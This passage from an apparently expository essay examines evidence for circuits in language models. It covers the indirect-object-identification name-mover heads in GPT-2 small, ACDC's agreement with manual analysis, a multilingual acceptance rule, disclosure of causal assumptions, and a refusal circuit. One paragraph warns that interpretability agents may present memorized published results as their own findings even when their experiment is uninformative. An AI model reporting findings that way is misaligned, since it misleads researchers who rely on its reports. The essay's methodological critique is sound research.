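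|---|---|---|---|
| From corrupted sentences | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.880 |
| From corrupted sentences | Logit difference | 0.589 | 0.777 |
| Zero | KL divergence | 0.539 | 0.458 |
| Zero | Logit difference | 0.447 | 0.424 |

When ACDC replaced activations with zeros, it recovered the circuit no better than random scores would. Subnetwork probing also did worse with zeros, falling from 0.823 to 0.486 for edges under KL divergence, but a simpler ranking of heads by importance hardly changed (0.789 and 0.792). The agreement between ACDC and the manual analysis therefore depends heavily on the kind of replacement they share. It doesn't depend on a shared metric, because ACDC agreed best when it used KL divergence, while Wang and colleagues had used the logit difference.

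ACDC missed the negative heads because its score was the logit difference. Removing one of these heads raises the logit difference, so a search designed to keep the difference high discards the head. With that score, Conmy and colleagues did not find the negative heads at any threshold. KL divergence penalises any change in the output, and ACDC kept both heads when it used this score with a low enough threshold.

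AI agents can also agree with a published result without providing independent evidence for it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 names heads 9.6 and 9.9 as the primary name movers but attributes the original work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research. An agent that has memorized the published heads can report them as findings even if its experiment is uninformative.

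### The claim that survives

The best-supported claim is that in GPT-2 small, on sentences like those in the templates, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 attend mainly to the unrepeated name and raise its logit by copying it. If patching were the only evidence, the heads might seem important only because of the three-name sentences it uses. The analyses of the weights and attention patterns make this unlikely because they don't use those sentences.

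The behavioural evidence is less specific. The model makes many more errors when both names occur twice. We would expect this from any model that relies on detecting repetition, whichever heads copy the name.

The evidence for stronger claims is weaker. The three heads aren't necessary, because removing them together reduces the logit difference by only 5%. The full list of 26 heads is also unsettled. Wang and colleagues tested its completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, which should affect both equally if the list is complete. Random sets of heads met this test, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads also came closer to the model's normal performance than the full circuit did (a gap of 0.1 compared with 0.46).

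The claim therefore holds for individual heads and their role, but not for the circuit's exact boundary or edges. It may not extend to other models. Wang and colleagues found that some heads in GPT-2 medium have a strong direct effect but attend to neither of the two names. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests the GPT-2 small circuit on other prompt formats and notes that few earlier studies had done this for any circuit.

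### An acceptance rule for multilingual models

Long (2025), in *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposes a formal test for deciding whether to accept a circuit. The researcher varies the language, script or style of an input while keeping its meaning fixed. Let M be the score for the behaviour. An intervention counts as a success if it meets the condition for its type:

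- Necessity: ablating the circuit lowers M by at least τ_N.
- Sufficiency: patching in the circuit's activations from an input with a different meaning moves M in the predicted direction by at least τ_S, without distorting the activations too much.
- Invariance: patching from an input with the same meaning in another language changes M by at most ε. So does patching only components that carry cues such as the language's identity.

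A circuit's score is the fraction of sampled interventions that succeed. Long accepts the circuit if this score reaches a threshold η both overall and in each language. To set η, the researcher applies the same test to placebo circuits, such as random ones, and chooses a threshold that few of them pass.

Long's example is translation into French, where the model may have to choose between masculine, feminine and inclusive forms such as "iel". Changing the source language from English to German preserves the meaning, but changing "he" to "she" does not. Because the circuit may contain different components in each language, a learned map converts activations from one language to another before patching when needed. To reduce the risk that a flexible map performs the computation attributed to the circuit, Long fits the maps on separate data and limits their distortion.

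Long planned to test the rule on versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Mistral 3 and on the translation model MADLAD-400. The paper contains a protocol and expected outcomes but no results, so we don't yet know whether the rule rejects more spurious circuits than ordinary patching.

Pooling the three conditions into one score can also let through a circuit that fails one of them completely. Suppose necessity tests make up a tenth of the interventions and η is 0.85. A circuit that fails every necessity test but passes everything else scores 0.90, which is above the threshold. Requiring a minimum score for each condition would prevent this, but might exclude components that are part of the mechanism. The name movers would fail any necessity test that required a drop of more than 5%, even though they copy the name in the intact model.

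The rule triangulates between inputs more than between methods, because every test ablates or patches activations and measures the same score M. If patching gives a misleading result in English, it could do the same in German and Spanish, and the circuit would pass in all three. The rule can reject a mechanism that depends on the language, but checking whether patching is misleading requires a different method, such as a weight analysis.

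### What authors should disclose

Two 2026 papers call on authors to explain how their evidence supports their claims. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten papers for identification assumptions, the conditions under which the data can establish a causal claim. None had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five used a validation score, such as faithfulness, as causal support without stating the assumptions that would justify this, and three did so partly. The sample was not random, and one person did the coding.

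In a larger audit, two people coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. But they read only the abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they could hardly have found one. Depending on how disagreements were settled, 19 or 26 of the papers substituted a validation score for an assumption. The coders' agreement on whether papers disclosed assumptions was low (κ = 0.26).

Lin and Liu want authors to do five things:

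1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, measure how much the conclusion depends on it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

They list three assumptions behind Wang and colleagues' circuit: that it contains every pathway for the task, that patching does not activate parallel circuits, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. They say Wang and colleagues never addressed the concern about parallel pathways. This is unfair, because the completeness test addresses it, and Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit failed that test. Even so, a numbered list of assumptions would have made it easier to see which claim the failure undermined.

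Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, focus on which question each result answers. Besides warning that every inference depends on how the researcher measures, they separate five questions, which for the name movers might be:

| Question | Evidence for the name movers |
|---|---|
| Is this the right unit to study? | Individual heads have large direct effects |
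| Does the model use the information? | Path patching changes the output |
| What does the component do? | Attention patterns and weights indicate copying |
| How do the components depend on each other? | Changing the S-inhibition heads' signal redirects the name movers' attention |
| What stays the same under other conditions? | Largely open for other prompt formats and models |

Hu and colleagues want authors to specify the behaviour to be explained, the operation attributed to each component, and predictions that distinguish that operation from others. They expect researchers to return to earlier questions as results come in, rather than work through a checklist. For example, they cite *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) among studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent while the components changed. Such a result would be a reason to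 make a claim about the algorithm rather than the components.

When researchers briefly silenced one side of a motor area in mice, the activity that prepares a movement soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, it did not recover by the end of the delay before the movement, which is evidence that each side can restore the other. The equivalent experiment in GPT-2 small would be to remove the name mover heads alone, the backup heads alone, and then both groups together.

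### When the evidence conflicts

Stegenga argues that philosophers have concentrated on cases where different kinds of evidence agree, although the evidence often conflicts in practice. When he wrote, epidemiologists disagreed about how influenza spreads. Clinical experience favoured close contact, while mathematical models and some animal experiments favoured transmission through the air. Such results may be inconsistent, and they may also be hard to compare, because each requires different background assumptions to relate it to the same hypothesis. Collecting another kind of evidence may only add to the conflict.

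Researchers have no agreed way to weight different kinds of evidence. Stegenga suggests judging each kind by its quality, its relevance to the hypothesis and the strength of its result, but people can disagree about all three. Combining the results with Bayes' theorem requires the probability of each result under each hypothesis, which is often unknown.

In a recent example from interpretability, *CircuitKIT* reports a circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, made up of 256 of the model's 364 components. On the patching test, the circuit recovered 85% of the difference in the refusal score between harmful and harmless requests. But setting everything outside the circuit to zero lowered the score on harmful requests below its normal level on harmless ones, so the model favoured complying.

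When methods disagree, one response is to discount each by its known error rates. Suppose that one component in ten matters, that patching and ablation each detect 80% of those and wrongly select 4.4% of the rest, and that their errors are independent. If patching selects a head and ablation does not, the probability that the head matters is 0.30. But if backup heads make ablation miss 80% of the components that matter, the probability rises to 0.63. Discounting therefore works only if the error rates were measured on networks with the same complications, such as backup heads, as the network being studied.

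Wimsatt's response is to explain why one method failed. Wang and colleagues explained the 5% drop by repeating path patching after removing the name movers, and found other heads that now affected the output directly. Their explanation is convincing because it predicted something they could check, whereas merely saying that "the model must have compensated" could rescue any claim.

When two methods answer different questions, it is often safest to narrow the claim. The refusal circuit can carry the difference between harmful and harmless requests while the rest of the model supplies ordinary activity, but it cannot produce refusals alone. The circuit's intended use also matters. *CircuitKIT* compared ten ways of scoring components on a question-answering task with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Those that did better on the patching test tended to preserve less accuracy when used to choose which 30%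 of components to remove (a rank correlation of −0.78). This result comes from one model, one task and one seed, but it is a reason not to treat a good patching score as evidence that a circuit will guide pruning well.

Sometimes the available evidence is not enough to settle whether a component belongs to a mechanism, and the researcher should suspend judgement. For example, ACDC selected heads 9.2 and 11.11 at a low threshold, but Wang and colleagues left them out. Either the search was too permissive or the manual analysis missed a small effect. Patching each head on new templates, with several replacement values, would help decide between these explanations.
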